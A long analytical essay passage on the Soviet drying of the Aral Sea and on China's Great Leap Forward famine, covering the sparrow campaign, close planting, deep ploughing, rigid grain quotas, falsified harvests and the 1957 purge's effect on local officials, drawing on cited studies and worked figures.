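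The Soviets knew they were sacrificing the sea, but they knew much less about what would follow. Kate Shields, who teaches environmental studies at Rhodes College, told New Lines Magazine that they "knew exactly what they were doing" and did it anyway, which is a fair description of the decision to give up the sea. The *Pravda* article, however, admitted that nobody yet had a full idea of the damage to the local economy. Resources for the Future's *The Disappearing Aral Sea* likewise says that planners foresaw harm to the sea but failed to anticipate dust storms, falling farm productivity and rising rates of illness and death.

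Some scientists had argued that salt from the seabed would be no great problem. They expected the retreating water to leave calcium salts first, which do little harm to plants. They thought more poisonous sodium salts would settle later and be held down by a hard crust of table salt. But the sodium salts settled along with the calcium salts, and the crust did not form. Some of these scientists had even hoped to farm the dry seabed. Other scientists claimed that the sea had almost no effect on the climate beyond its shore.

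The planners foresaw the loss of the sea but not the dust. They had less excuse for this failure than if nobody had warned them, because they ignored warnings from a few scientists, though even those warnings turned out to be too mild.

### The damage

Micklin and colleagues give these figures for the whole sea, which split into a northern and a southern part in the late 1980s.

| Year | Area (km²) | Volume (km³) | Salinity (grams per litre) |
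|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 67,499 | 1,089 | 10 |
| 1976 | 55,700 | 763 | 14 |
| 1989 | 39,734 | 364 | 30 |
| 2009 | 7,146 | 83 | 8 in the north, over 100 in the south |
| 2018 | 9,668 | 79 | 7 in the north, over 150 in the south-west |

The area grew between 2009 and 2018 because water sometimes spreads over the shallow eastern basin, which dried out completely in the summer of 2014.

Fishermen caught 48,000 tonnes of fish in the Aral Sea in 1957, but by the early 1980s the commercial catch had fallen to zero. The shallow waters where fish spawned turned salty before the open sea did, so in the 1960s adult fish could still live in the open sea but had trouble breeding. By the late 1970s many species were producing no young. About 60,000 jobs had depended on the fishery. Canneries in the former ports of Aralsk and Muynak stayed open by processing fish that the state hauled in from the Atlantic,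 Pacific and Arctic.

Dust storms big enough for satellites to detect began in 1975. Scientists counted 29 large ones by 1981, and most blew south-west over the farms of the Amu Darya delta. Micklin cites an estimate that the wind carried 43 million tonnes of salt a year off the seabed. Wise (2026), in *National Geographic*, puts the current amount of salt, fertiliser and pesticide at more than 100 million tons a year.

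The local climate also changed. At Kungrad, south of the sea, the average May temperature was about 3°C higher in 1960–81 than in 1935–60, while October became colder. Diverting water to irrigate cotton had helped shorten the growing season in the northern delta by about ten days, and cotton plantations there had to switch to rice.

The river water that reached the towns of the delta became scarcer and dirtier. The government started building a 200-kilometre pipeline to supply Nukus, a city of 152,000 people. People in the region have high rates of illness, but it is hard to tell how much the drying sea contributed. EBSCO's *Supreme Soviet Declares the Aral Sea a Disaster Area* lists respiratory disease, infant mortality and birth defects among the Karakalpaks, the indigenous people of the Amu Darya delta. Soviet writers whom Micklin cites blamed bad drinking water for throat cancer and for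 intestinal illness, especially in children. Micklin and colleagues also blame salt dust and poorer diets after the loss of the fish.

These explanations are all plausible, but the same families breathed the dust, drank from rivers full of runoff from cotton fields, and lost their incomes. A district's high disease rate cannot show which of these caused it. The distinction matters because pesticides would have run into the rivers even if the sea had stayed full.

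A 1983 study estimated the annual damage along the lower Amu Darya at 92.6 million rubles. Losses to fishing, hunting and shipping made up 52 per cent of this, and losses to farming, which the scheme was supposed to benefit, another 42 per cent. A 1986 magazine article gave a total of 1.5 to 2 billion rubles a year for the wider region, without explaining the figure. Even that total might not have changed the planners' minds, since irrigated land produced more than 90 per cent of the basin's harvest.

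In the early 1950s the Soviet military chose Vozrozhdeniya, a small island in the middle of the sea, to test biological weapons because it was so isolated. The shrinking sea joined it to the mainland in 2001. The year before, the United States had helped Uzbekistan destroy any germs that might have survived there.

### False harvests and Siberian rivers

Moscow set cotton quotas for each republic, and officials' careers depended on meeting them. Aleksandr Asarin, a Soviet hydrologist who had seen in the 1960s that the sea was doomed, later recalled that nobody at a lower level would have dared to contradict a plan the Politburo had approved.

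They did lie about the results. Uzbekistan grew most of the Soviet Union's cotton, and Sharof Rashidov, who led its Communist Party from 1959 to 1983, kept reporting harvests that pleased Moscow. In the 1980s investigators found that officials had invented part of them. Farm managers and processing plants recorded cotton that nobody had picked, shared the state's payments for it, and bribed people further up to accept the figures. Estimates vary, but a common one is up to a million tonnes a year, out of reported harvests of about six million. In 1988 a court convicted Yuri Churbanov, the son-in-law of the former Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, of taking bribes. Critics accused the chief investigators of forcing confessions, and Uzbekistan restored Rashidov's reputation after independence. (China's officials had invented grain two decades earlier, with far worse results.)

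Soviet engineers planned to bring in more water. The first stage would have taken 27 km³ a year from the Ob and Irtysh, which flow north to the Arctic, and sent it 2,500 kilometres south to the Amu Darya. Central Asian leaders were enthusiastic, but some scientists and a group of Russian writers objected that it would severely damage the regions losing the water. The two sides argued in public, and Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Desiccation of the Aral Sea Texts* includes two articles from the debate, both dated 10 March 1982: "The Calculations Are Convincing" and "The Idea Is Intriguing, But …".

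The engineers were finishing the design in 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Gorbachev and his advisers thought that the project was a poor investment and that Central Asia could solve its problems more cheaply by using its own water better. In August 1986 the party and the government ordered design and construction to stop. Unlike the scientists whose warnings about the Aral had failed, the critics of the Siberian plan had the support of well-known writers and a leader who already wanted to save the money.

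The canal would probably not have rescued the sea. Even if all 27 km³ had reached it, the sea would only have stayed at about its 1987 size, and the plan's main purpose was to irrigate more land.

### The northern sea since the dam

After the sea split, the Syr Darya fed the small northern part, and its excess water ran south and evaporated. In 1992 local authorities built an earth dike across the gap between the two parts. It broke several times, and in April 1999 a storm destroyed it and killed two people. Kazakhstan and the World Bank replaced it with the 13-kilometre Kok-Aral dike and dam, finished in 2005 at a cost of $23.2 million.

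The northern sea reached its intended level of 42 metres above the Baltic within months. Its salinity fell below that of 1960, native fish returned from the river, and the catch rose from 695 tonnes in 2005 to 6,000 in 2016. The dam worked because the northern sea is small. Micklin and colleagues calculated that it needs about 3.24 km³ of river water a year to stay at that level, while the whole sea had once needed about 56 km³.

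The northern Aral Sea has since lost some of its gains. Between 2021 and 2024 its level dropped by about 1.8 metres and local fishers reported smaller catches, according to New Lines Magazine. The Kazakh government emphasises that the sea's volume recovered from 18.9 km³ in 2022 to 23.4 km³ in 2026, according to figures published in Ак Жайык's *Обмеление Каспия и экосистема Арала*. But Micklin and colleagues estimated 28.8 km³ for 2018. If the figures are comparable, the sea has regained less than half of the water it lost after 2018.

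The northern sea also seems to be getting too little water. In July 2026, Kazakhstan's water ministry said it had sent the sea 1.4 km³ since the previous October (Kemelova, 2026, *Kazakhstan Steps Up Aral Restoration, Water Infrastructure and Conservation Reforms*). In August, it put the total since the same date at about 1.2 km³ (Ли, 2026, *Северный Арал получил около 1,2 млрд кубометров воды с октября 2025 года*). A running total cannot go down, so at least one figure is wrong, but both are far below 3.24 km³. The ministry's guaranteed minimum of 2 km³ a year is also too low. Other signs are better. Salinity was down by a tenth from the year before, and fishermen caught 4,200 tonnes in the first half of 2026. The government plans to rebuild the dam, raise the water level to 44 metres and increase the volume to 34 km³ within five or six years.

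The southern sea is still shrinking. The dam keeps the Syr Darya's water in the north, and little of the Amu Darya reaches the sea. No fish can live in the southern sea, though people harvest brine shrimp eggs there, which fish farms buy as feed. Wise puts the area of all the remaining water in 2025 at 1,960 square miles, or about 5,100 square kilometres.

The Aral Sea fell to a similar level in the Middle Ages, probably because people had diverted the Amu Darya, and had refilled by the mid-1600s after the river returned. Refilling it now would take an inflow of 56 km³ a year for more than a century, although most of its area would be back within 45 years. The region's roughly 60 million people depend on that water, and Afghanistan is digging a canal that could take up to a third of the Amu Darya's flow after 2028.

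### Whether better execution would have helped

Faster canal building would have dried the sea sooner but not further, because its final size depends on how much river water people use each year. Slower building would have left fewer farms and towns relying on the canals when the dust storms began. That would have made it easier to cut irrigation, but only if the planners had been willing to do so. Satellites showed the storms from 1975, yet farmers still added about a million hectares of irrigated land between 1980 and 1987.

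Full compliance with the cotton quotas would have left the Aral Sea with even less water. Some officials reported cotton that was never grown, and that cotton used no water. If they had actually grown another million tonnes a year, they would have needed 400,000 more hectares, at about 2.5 tonnes a hectare. Fields in the basin took about 18,500 cubic metres of water per hectare in 1980, and about two-thirds of it never returned to the rivers. The extra cotton would therefore have used up about 5 km³ a year, almost as much as the average of 5.2 km³ a year that the sea received from 1981 to 1985.

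Obeying orders to save water did not help the sea either, because nobody had ordered farmers to leave the saved water in the rivers. After the government imposed limits in 1982, reported withdrawals fell to 13,700 cubic metres per hectare by 1987, but farmers were irrigating more land and the rivers' flow into the sea had dropped almost to zero. Similarly, Uzbekistan has cut its use of irrigation water by 8 km³ a year since 2021, according to an official Wise interviewed, but no more water has reached the sea.

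With honest harvest figures, Moscow would have known that the diversion was earning less than it thought. That might have persuaded the leaders to give up on the poorest land, or to demand more water to make up the shortfall. They had little left to learn about the sea itself. They had accepted its loss in advance, and from 1976 the state ran a national research programme on the problem. The fishermen and the Karakalpaks, who had the best reasons to refuse the plan, had no power to do so.

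Honesty with the public could have done more. Micklin and Aladin write in *Reclaiming the Aral Sea* that the Soviet government hid the sea's decline until 1985, although *Pravda* had printed a forecast of it in 1968. The government did not appoint a special commission on the region's ecological problems until December 1986. The commission's 1987 report, which came twelve years after the first big storms, recommended better drinking water and health care for the people around the sea.

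## The Great Leap Forward: sparrows, close planting and deep ploughing

Mao Zedong, the leader of China's Communist Party, launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to make the country rich and communist within a few years. He thought China's hundreds of millions of peasants were an underused asset. The Party merged farms into communes of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 people, sent peasants to smelt steel and dig canals, and ordered farming methods that would supposedly multiply the harvest. Harvests fell instead, and between 1959 and 1961 China suffered the deadliest famine on record. Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 to 45 million. The Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward* gives 30 million, about one person in twenty. The estimates differ so much because the population records of those years are poor and demographers must estimate how many people would have died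 without the famine.

The state made the famine worse by collecting too much grain because it relied on false harvest reports. But there was also less grain to collect, partly because peasants had obeyed orders to kill sparrows, plant crops close together and dig up the subsoil.

### The case against the sparrow

In 1955, while Mao was drafting a long-term plan for agriculture, farmers told him that sparrows ate their grain. He added the sparrow to a list of "four pests", with rats, flies and mosquitoes, that the country was to wipe out within seven years. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that hardly anybody objected to listing the other three, which spread disease, but many scientists objected to listing the sparrow.

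The farmers were right that sparrows eat grain, especially in winter. But in spring and summer the birds also eat insects, which can make up 70 to 80 per cent of their chicks' diet. The planners counted the grain that sparrows ate without subtracting the crops they saved by eating insects.

Zhu Xi, a biologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Mao that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of insects and had to bring in birds from abroad. Zhu also pointed to cities in the United States and Australia that had imported sparrows to control pests. He asked for more research before anyone decided whether the birds did more harm than good, but Mao went ahead. *Killing Sparrows to Grow*, an essay on the campaign, traces such decisions to the Party's uneasy relationship with scientists, whom it had distrusted in its first years in power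 and only recently recruited to help plan the country's development.

The mass killing began in the spring of 1958. Millions of state employees and volunteers tore down nests, smashed eggs and shot at birds with slingshots. They banged pots and pans to keep the sparrows from landing until they dropped from exhaustion. When the Polish embassy in Beijing refused to let people in to chase the sparrows sheltering there, a crowd reportedly surrounded it and drummed for two days, and the Poles had to shovel away the dead birds. By the end of 1959, people had killed about two billion sparrows.

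That year insects spread through the countryside and stripped the leaves from city trees. In November Zhang Jinfu, the Party secretary of the Academy of Sciences, sent Mao a report on the harms and benefits of sparrows, with figures on their diet and a summary of foreign research. Mao read it, and in March 1960 decided that people should stop killing sparrows and kill bedbugs instead. Zhu had made much the same case before the campaign started. By the time Zhang wrote, the insect damage supported that case, and it probably helped that the warning came from a Party official.

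The leaders seem to have believed in the campaign. In 1960 Tan Zhenlin, a vice premier, still said that it had greatly reduced the damage sparrows did and that crop yields were rising steadily. The insect outbreaks were therefore an unanticipated consequence in Merton's sense, though the Academy's biologists had foreseen them.

According to popular accounts, China then imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union. Frank and colleagues had trouble confirming this, and even if it is true, the imports replaced only one bird in 8,000.

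### How much grain the sparrows had saved

Nobody had counted China's sparrows before the campaign, so Frank and colleagues estimated where they had lived. Their ecological model combines recent sightings by birdwatchers with data on climate, soil and elevation to score how well each county suits sparrows. If sparrows protected crops, killing them should have done the most damage in counties with high scores.

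The researchers took harvest figures from local histories, which county committees compiled from their archives, mostly in the 1990s. Official statistics from the Great Leap Forward are unreliable because officials were trying to meet national targets, but by the 1990s people had little reason to exaggerate the 1959 harvest. The sample covers 610 rural counties that grew rice, wheat or both.

The method compares changes in output rather than levels. Suppose rice output fell by 15,000 tonnes in counties with many sparrows and by 10,000 tonnes in counties with few. The rest of the Great Leap presumably hurt both groups, so subtracting the 10,000 tonnes leaves 5,000 as the estimated effect of losing the sparrows.

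Frank and colleagues compared 1954–57 with 1958–61. For each increase of one standard deviation in a county's sparrow score, rice output fell by an extra 3,129 tonnes, or 5.3 per cent of the average county's output, and wheat output by an extra 1,145 tonnes, or 8.7 per cent. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average, so these figures are the difference in losses between an average county and one that suits sparrows fairly well, not the total loss in either. When the researchers divided the counties into high-scoring and low-scoring halves, the high-scoring half lost an extra 8,130 tonnes of rice and 1,460 tonnes of wheat per county, about 14 and 11 per cent of the average.

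Death rates were also higher in the high-scoring counties. In 1960, the worst year of the famine, an increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with 3.3 extra deaths per 1,000 people, compared with an average death rate of 33.9 per 1,000. The researchers estimated that killing the sparrows reduced rice and wheat output nationwide by about 27 million tonnes, roughly a fifth of the output lost in the famine, and caused nearly two million deaths. That would be between 4 and 12 per cent of the famine's victims, depending on the estimate of the total death toll.

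All this depends on the assumption that, without the sparrow campaign, harvests in high-scoring and low-scoring counties would have followed similar paths. It would fail if, for example, officials in sparrow country were also keener on the rest of the Great Leap. The researchers checked this in several ways:

- Before 1958, output in the high-scoring counties was not falling relative to the others.
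- The results held up when the researchers allowed for population and for how well each county suited rice and wheat.
- They also held up after adjustments for provincial measures of zeal, such as how many people ate in communal canteens and how fast steel production grew.
- Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did not decline in the high-scoring counties.

The sweet potato evidence is weaker than it looks, because the government let peasants grow sweet potatoes for their own use from 1960, and most of the extra growth in sparrow habitat came after 1961. The test of zeal is also imperfect, because provinces that reported killing more sparrows per square kilometre tended to have more people in communal canteens, though the researchers attribute this to three unusual provinces.

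The sparrow score is a rough measure. When the researchers tested the same model on bird counts from the United States, it explained only about a fifth of the variation for sparrows and their closest relatives. They had no county records of insects, so they could not show directly that more pests appeared where more sparrows had died. In their simple simulation of predators and prey, losing up to a fifth of the predators could increase crop damage by as much as 40 per cent, because the surviving insects go on to breed.

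The estimate of lost grain is better supported than the estimate of deaths. The extra deaths are clear in 1960, but when the researchers used the full range of sparrow scores and averaged over 1958–61, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. The state also raised its grain demands in the same counties, so some of the people counted would have survived the crop losses if it had taken less. The researchers also had to assume that losses rose linearly with the sparrow score to turn differences between counties into a national total. The figure of two million deaths is therefore rough, but the campaign very probably made the famine worse.

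### Close planting

In 1958 the Party promoted an eight-point programme for farming, which people called Mao's "Eight-Point Charter". It called for deep ploughing, more fertiliser, irrigation, better seeds, close planting, pest control, better tools and careful field management. Most of these are sensible in moderation. (Pest control was on the list in the same year that peasants were killing the sparrows.)

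The theory behind close planting came from Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist who rejected modern genetics and dominated Soviet biology under Stalin. He taught that plants of the same species do not compete with each other. Fourie writes in *What was the Great Leap Forward?* that Mao brought in Soviet pseudo-scientists who advocated both close planting and deep ploughing. If Lysenko had been right, a farmer who planted twice as many seeds could have harvested twice as much. But plants often compete most with others of their own species, because they need the same things at the same time and depth.

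Suppose a square metre of wheat holds 100 plants, each of which yields 3 grams of grain, for a total of 300 grams. If a farmer plants 500 instead, the plants share the same amount of sunlight. Each one still has to grow a stem and leaves before it can fill grain, so much more of the light goes into straw. If each plant now yields 0.4 grams, the total falls to 200 grams. Tall, thin stems also fall over easily, and mould spreads in the damp air between them. Extra fertiliser and water do not relieve the shortage of light, and can make the plants shade each other more.

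Close planting also wasted food. If a farmer normally sows 100 kilograms of seed to harvest 1,000, planting ten times as densely would take 1,000 kilograms, as much as the whole normal harvest.

According to Onoue, in *Chinese Agriculture in the Second Five-Year Plan Period*, peasants planted several times as densely as before, and in places ten times, in ordinary fields as well as experimental ones. Onoue adds that the government had repeatedly tested the farming measures of 1958 during the previous five years, but now pushed them further than before. This is plausible for close planting, since planting somewhat closer can raise the yield where farmers have left gaps. But that is not evidence that planting ten times as densely would also raise it.

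### Deep ploughing

Farmers usually ploughed five or six inches deep. Jones and Poleman (1962), in *Communes and the Agricultural Crisis in Communist China*, report that the new orders generally called for a foot or more, and in some cases ten feet. This was meant to help roots grow deeper and reach more food and water. Official propaganda promised that deep ploughing alone could increase yields as much as fivefold.

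Loosening deep soil can help where a hard layer stops roots from growing, but turning it over is riskier. Most of the nutrients and decayed plant matter in a field are near the surface, where generations of farmers have spread manure. The subsoil is poorer and often denser, and in dry regions it may be salty. Turning it up buries the fertile soil and leaves farmers sowing in subsoil that can take years of manuring to improve. In a rice paddy, digging can also break the packed layer that keeps water from draining away. Terentii Maltsev, a well-known Soviet advocate of deep tillage, avoided part of this problem with a plough that loosened the soil without turning it over, whereas the Chinese method, as Onoue describes it, did turn the soil over.

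By the end of 1958, peasants had reportedly deep-ploughed about 55 million hectares, half of the country's farmland. They did much of the work by hand. In one county near Beijing, peasants dug 66,000 acres for winter wheat to a depth of 1.2 to 1.5 feet, mostly with spades. That meant turning about 110 million cubic metres of earth, which would have taken 100,000 people nearly four months at ten cubic metres per person per day. They then added 150 tons of fertiliser an acre. Officials predicted a harvest of 15 tons an acre, about ten times the average in Denmark, which had the world's highest wheat yields.

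Much of the fertiliser was of little use. Peasants met their targets with pond mud, chimney soot and earth from old walls. In early 1958, between 20 and 30 per cent of the rural workforce was collecting fertiliser.

In 1959 the government replaced deep ploughing and close planting with what it called "rational" adjustments. Onoue writes that in practice it suspended both. Nobody seems to have worked out how much either practice reduced the grain harvest. The same fields also had new fertiliser, irrigation and managers, so it was impossible to tell from a poor harvest which change was to blame.

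### Fewer workers and less land

The Party gave farmers these orders while it was taking many of them away from farming. Jones and Poleman cite a claim that the steel campaign of autumn 1958 employed 100 million people, directly or indirectly, at its peak. In Guangdong, seven million peasants, half the province's rural workforce, went into the mountains to collect iron ore and coal, then hurried back to finish the harvest. Modern industry could use little of the metal from the backyard furnaces. In the winter, the same peasants worked on canals and flood defences.

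The planners assumed that the countryside had workers to spare. This may have been true for much of the year, but not at harvest time, when grain rots if nobody brings it in. The economists Li, Lu and colleagues (2012) compared farm labour and grain output across provinces during the Great Leap and rejected the idea that workers could leave the land without reducing the harvest.

Planners also reduced the land under grain. They believed the enormous harvests reported in 1958, and talked of growing food on a third of the land, planting trees on another third and leaving the rest fallow. For 1959 they ordered a smaller area of autumn-sown grain, which at normal yields would have meant a smaller harvest even if everybody had farmed perfectly.

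The government stopped publishing production figures after 1959, so outsiders had to estimate them. Early estimates, given below for grain and tubers in millions of tonnes, differ widely.

| Year | Official | Onoue | Jones and Poleman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 185 | 185 | 185 |
| 1958 | 375, later revised to 250 | 200 | 210 |
| 1959 | 270 | 180 | 192 |
| 1960 | none | 150 | 185 |
| 1961 | none | 165 | 185 |

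Later evidence supports the lower estimates. In the county records that Frank and colleagues collected, rice and wheat output in 1959–61 fell back to its 1951–52 level.

The government blamed three years of natural disasters. Onoue thought bad weather, which affected about half of the farmland, was one of the main causes, but later researchers found no sudden change in basic weather conditions. Schmalzer (2019), in *China's Great Leap Famine*, observes that historians critical of socialism are among the quickest to dismiss the weather as a cause, while sympathisers are readier to grant it some role. Economists have added other explanations: peasants who could no longer leave a commune had less reason to work hard in it, and many had killed and eaten their draught animals when the farms were collectivised. If the estimate for the sparrows is about right, all these causes together account for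 the other four-fifths of the lost output.

### What a slower start would have shown

The Party's Central Committee called for communes throughout the countryside on 29 August 1958. By the end of October, officials claimed that 98 per cent of peasant households belonged to one. Local officials had been moving quickly since the previous year. In Huaiyang county, according to Li Xuefeng's 2007 study, the Party committee ordered a mass irrigation drive in November 1957, eight days after an editorial in the *People's Daily*. In December the committee set a target of raising grain yields by 38 per cent in one year.

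A badly planted field fails at its first harvest, however many others are planted the same way. The detection lag is therefore fixed, and the harm grows in proportion to the speed of the rollout. A trial of deep ploughing on 100 hectares in each of China's roughly 1,500 farming counties would have covered 150,000 hectares, less than a third of one per cent of the area that peasants dug up. It would have shown by the following summer whether the method worked. So would a comparison with a few counties that had refused to change their methods, if officials had weighed both harvests honestly.

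The experimental fields of 1958 could not serve this purpose. They received deeper ploughing, denser planting, more fertiliser and better irrigation all at once, and officials used them to show what the new methods could achieve, not to find out whether they worked. Drawing attention to a disappointing result was also dangerous. Schmalzer notes that people who doubted the campaign risked being labelled "rightist" or "counter-revolutionary", which could lead to their deaths.

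A local trial would have worked less well for sparrows. If one county had killed its birds, others would have flown in from neighbouring counties, and the campaign might have looked harmless. Even across a whole province the damage could have been hard to see. The estimated gap between the high-scoring and low-scoring halves of the country was 14 per cent for rice, and a county's harvest can easily vary that much with the weather. Frank and colleagues needed hundreds of counties to measure it. A few counties that refused to kill their sparrows would probably not have settled the argument, but their surviving birds could have repopulated the counties around them.

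Keeping to the original timetable would have helped more. The draft plan allowed seven years to wipe out the sparrows, and the campaign nearly did it in two. If people had spread the killing evenly over seven years from the spring of 1958, they would have killed about 570 million birds by March 1960 instead of two billion, and the survivors could have bred. But fewer dead sparrows would have meant fewer insects, so the scientists might have taken longer to convince Mao.

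By 1960 the differences between places were large enough for anyone with accurate figures to see. Anhui and Jiangxi are neighbouring farming provinces. The historian Cao Shuji estimated that the famine killed 18.4 per cent of the people in Anhui and 1.1 per cent of those in Jiangxi between 1958 and 1962, according to a comparison published by China in Perspective in 2017. The journalist Yang Jisheng's totals are much lower, at 2.26 million deaths in Anhui and 133,000 in Jiangxi, but the gap is still enormous. Leaders who compared the two provinces would have seen that something had gone much more wrong in Anhui, but not whether the cause was the farming or the grain collection.

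## The Great Leap Forward: grain collection and the obedience of officials

The sparrow campaign and the new farming methods left China with less grain, but the number of deaths in a village also depended on how much of the harvest officials took. Some officials collected everything their superiors demanded and also invented record harvests, while others took less. Death rates varied widely across China's roughly two thousand counties, so researchers can compare places where officials carried out their orders in full with places where they held back. This comparison provides more direct evidence about obedience than any of the other disasters does.

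### Quotas and failed harvests

In 1953 the state closed the private grain market and made peasants sell it a set amount of grain at low prices. By late 1958 the communes controlled the whole harvest. Peasants ate in communal canteens, and could not legally store grain at home or move somewhere that had more. The grain that left the villages fed the cities, filled the state's reserves and paid for foreign machinery.

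Planners in Beijing set a quota for each province at the start of the year. Each province divided its quota among its prefectures, which divided their shares among their counties. In principle, a quota was the expected harvest minus the food and seed that local people needed. Officials estimated the harvest from the latest figures they had checked. Checking often took more than a year, so a quota could depend on a harvest two years old. Officials collected the quota in October and November, even if the crop had failed.

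Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) argue in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961* that this system could starve people in a country with enough food. They imagine two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of grain a year. In a normal year, region A grows 250 tons and region B grows 170. One year in five, the harvest is a fifth smaller, so A grows 200 tons and B 136. Together, the two regions grow an average of about 403 tons a year. The planners want each region and the city to have a third of this average, or about 134 tons, so every year they take 106 tons from A and 29 from B.

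| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Left after the quota | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left after the quota | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year, the country has 336 tons and needs only 300, yet people go hungry in A, the region that grew the most. A's harvest falls by 50 tons and B's by 34, but the quotas do not reflect either loss. If officials waited to see the harvest and then took 88 tons from A and 24 from B, each region would have 112 tons.

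The records of 19 provinces fit the example. In ordinary years, provinces that grew more grain per person had about the same death rates as the others, but in the worst famine years their death rates were higher. The pattern also appeared within provinces. Meng and colleagues used the 1990 census to count survivors by birth year in 511 counties, and found that the famine had reduced their numbers most where the climate and soil were best for grain. They then estimated how much a province's death rate rose when its harvest fell short of what planners would have expected, and concluded that the rigid quotas accounted for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's deaths.

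That share is a rough estimate. It combines the harm from taking too much grain with the harm from sending relief too late, because the data cannot separate them. The sample also leaves out Sichuan, the province where the most people died.

Meng and colleagues also argue that the countryside as a whole kept almost three times as much food as it needed to avoid mass deaths. They estimate that villagers kept an average of 237 kilograms of grain each from the 1959 harvest, and they assume that the average person, counting children, could survive on the equivalent of about 82 kilograms a year. That assumption is very low. The state's own minimum ration for a city adult who did little physical work was 165 kilograms. Measured against that ration, the average villager would still have had enough, but with much less to spare.

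Sichuan's villagers did not have enough grain even on average. Bramall's *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962* puts subsistence at about 200 kilograms per person and reports that the grain available to each villager fell from 197 kilograms in 1957 to 133 in 1959. If the state had taken the same share in 1959 as in 1957, each villager would have had 155 kilograms. Lighter collection would have saved lives, but it could not have prevented a famine in Sichuan without grain from other provinces.

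### Invented harvests

Fixed quotas helped the planners by giving officials less reason to lie, since lying could not lower that year's quota. Before 1958, officials who lied usually reported too little grain, which left more for the villagers or for themselves. Newspapers listed this practice among "ten evils".

In 1958 officials began to lie by overstating harvests instead of understating them. Mao wanted a leap in production, and county leaders competed to announce record yields, which people called "satellites" after the Soviet Sputnik. The *People's Daily* printed hundreds of them. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) cites estimates by the sociologist Andrew Walder that reported grain output was 88 per cent above the true figure in 1958 and 59 per cent above it in 1959. The government announced a 1958 harvest of 375 million tonnes, which by Walder's estimate was really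 about 200 million.

At the end of 1958, the Party secretary of Yingjing county in Sichuan reported that output had doubled in a year. It had actually fallen by more than a fifth, so the reported harvest was at least two and a half times the real one. The next year the secretary reported another doubling and was promoted. The county's death rate during the famine reached 151 per thousand, compared with a national rate of about 11 per thousand in 1957. The case is from *Social Embeddedness, Local Officials and China's Great Famine* (Hu, Yao and You, 2023).

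The state aimed to take 80 to 90 per cent of the surplus, meaning whatever the peasants did not need. The false figures showed an enormous surplus, so the quotas rose. Between 1957 and 1959 the amount of grain the state took rose by 40 per cent while output fell by 13 per cent, so its share of the harvest grew by about three-fifths.

A small exaggeration can make a shortage much worse. Suppose officials in region A persuade the planners to expect 10 per cent more grain from it, or 264 tons instead of 240. The planners think they have 427 tons to share, so they take about 122 tons from A. In the bad year, A is left with 78 tons instead of 94, and its shortage grows from 6 tons to 22. B, whose officials told the truth, gives up less than before.

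A flexible system would have limited this damage, because collectors could have corrected the quota once they saw the crop. Instead, when collectors did not find the grain officials had reported, they accused peasants of hiding it. They ransacked homes, interrogated heads of households and withheld rations.

Some peasants and village leaders did hide grain, and it helped them survive. Bramall notes that fewer people died where local leaders reported less than the true harvest, or where peasants ate the crop before it ripened. Exaggerated reports, by contrast, led to deaths. But because so many villages had hidden grain in the past, an official who truthfully reported a bad harvest sounded as if he were hiding a good one.

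### The effect of the 1957 purge

Officials had a strong reason to exaggerate. In 1957 Mao invited criticism of the Party and then punished the people who had offered it. By the time this Anti-Rightist Campaign ended in 1958, the Party had branded nearly half a million people "rightists" and sent many of them to labour camps. Criticising the grain quotas was one of the main grounds for the label, and in 83 counties with suitable records, government employees made up an average of 60 per cent of the victims. Their colleagues learned that it was safer to show enthusiasm for the policy than to question it.

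To measure the effect, He and Wu searched local histories of 2,062 counties and found the number of victims for 1,389. They then compared how grain collection and death rates changed after 1957 in counties with many victims and counties with few. They counted a county as overcollecting when it left peasants with less than 165 kilograms of grain each. A county with 226 victims was 11 percentage points more likely to overcollect during the Great Leap than one with 55. Its predicted death rate in a famine year was 28 per thousand instead of 26.

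Two extra deaths per thousand is a small part of the famine's death toll, but comparing counties probably misses some of the purge's effect. Officials in counties with few victims also knew what had happened elsewhere, and any fear that spread across the whole country would not show up as a difference between counties.

The purge also seems to have encouraged lying. He and Wu collected 1,888 record yields that the *People's Daily* had attributed to 865 counties, and found that counties with more purge victims were more likely to announce a record, though this result is statistically weaker than those for grain and deaths. Two earlier campaigns, against suspected counter-revolutionaries and against corruption, had no similar effect on grain collection or mortality, which makes it less likely that the purge results simply reflect which places had brutal governments.

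Local histories often leave out the victims of state violence, and a third of the counties have no figure for the purge, but He and Wu found that death rates in these counties were not unusual. They also compared counties on either side of the front line in the civil war of 1946–49, which should otherwise have been similar because chance in the fighting decided where the line ran. Counties just beyond the line, which the Communists took later, had more purge victims in 1957 and a death rate about a fifth higher in 1960.

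Counties that fell late, however, were also more likely to have leaders from another province, because the Communists sent tens of thousands of northern officials to govern the places they captured as they advanced.

### Officials who came from the area

These outsiders often spoke a different dialect from the people they governed and owed their positions to superiors far away. Hu and colleagues traced the home provinces of Party secretaries and governors in more than 1,200 counties. A county where natives of the province held these posts throughout 1950–58 would have had about 10 fewer deaths per thousand people each year during the famine than a county where outsiders held them over the same period. This is a large difference, since the average county's death rate rose by about 17 per thousand between the years before the famine and 1960.

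During the Great Leap, native officials adjusted the share of grain they collected to the size of the harvest, though they did not clearly take a smaller share on average. Where they were in charge, a harvest 10 per cent smaller went with a collection rate about 5 per cent lower, such as 28.5 per cent of the crop instead of 30. Where outsiders were in charge, the rate hardly responded to the current harvest and followed the previous year's instead. Native officials therefore partly corrected the fault that Meng and colleagues had found in the quotas. Hu and colleagues cannot tell whether these officials did so by reporting harvests more truthfully or by collecting less than they were told to.

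Hu and colleagues use the date when the Communists took over a county to argue that outsiders caused extra deaths, while He and Wu use nearly the same dividing line to argue that purges did. Each argument works only if the date affected the famine through the one cause and not the other. Hu and colleagues also find that native leaders purged fewer people, but He and Wu find no sign of this among Party secretaries. It is fairly clear that the counties taken late suffered more, but the date alone is not enough to tell how much of this was due to purges and how much to outsiders.

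### Places that were hard to reach

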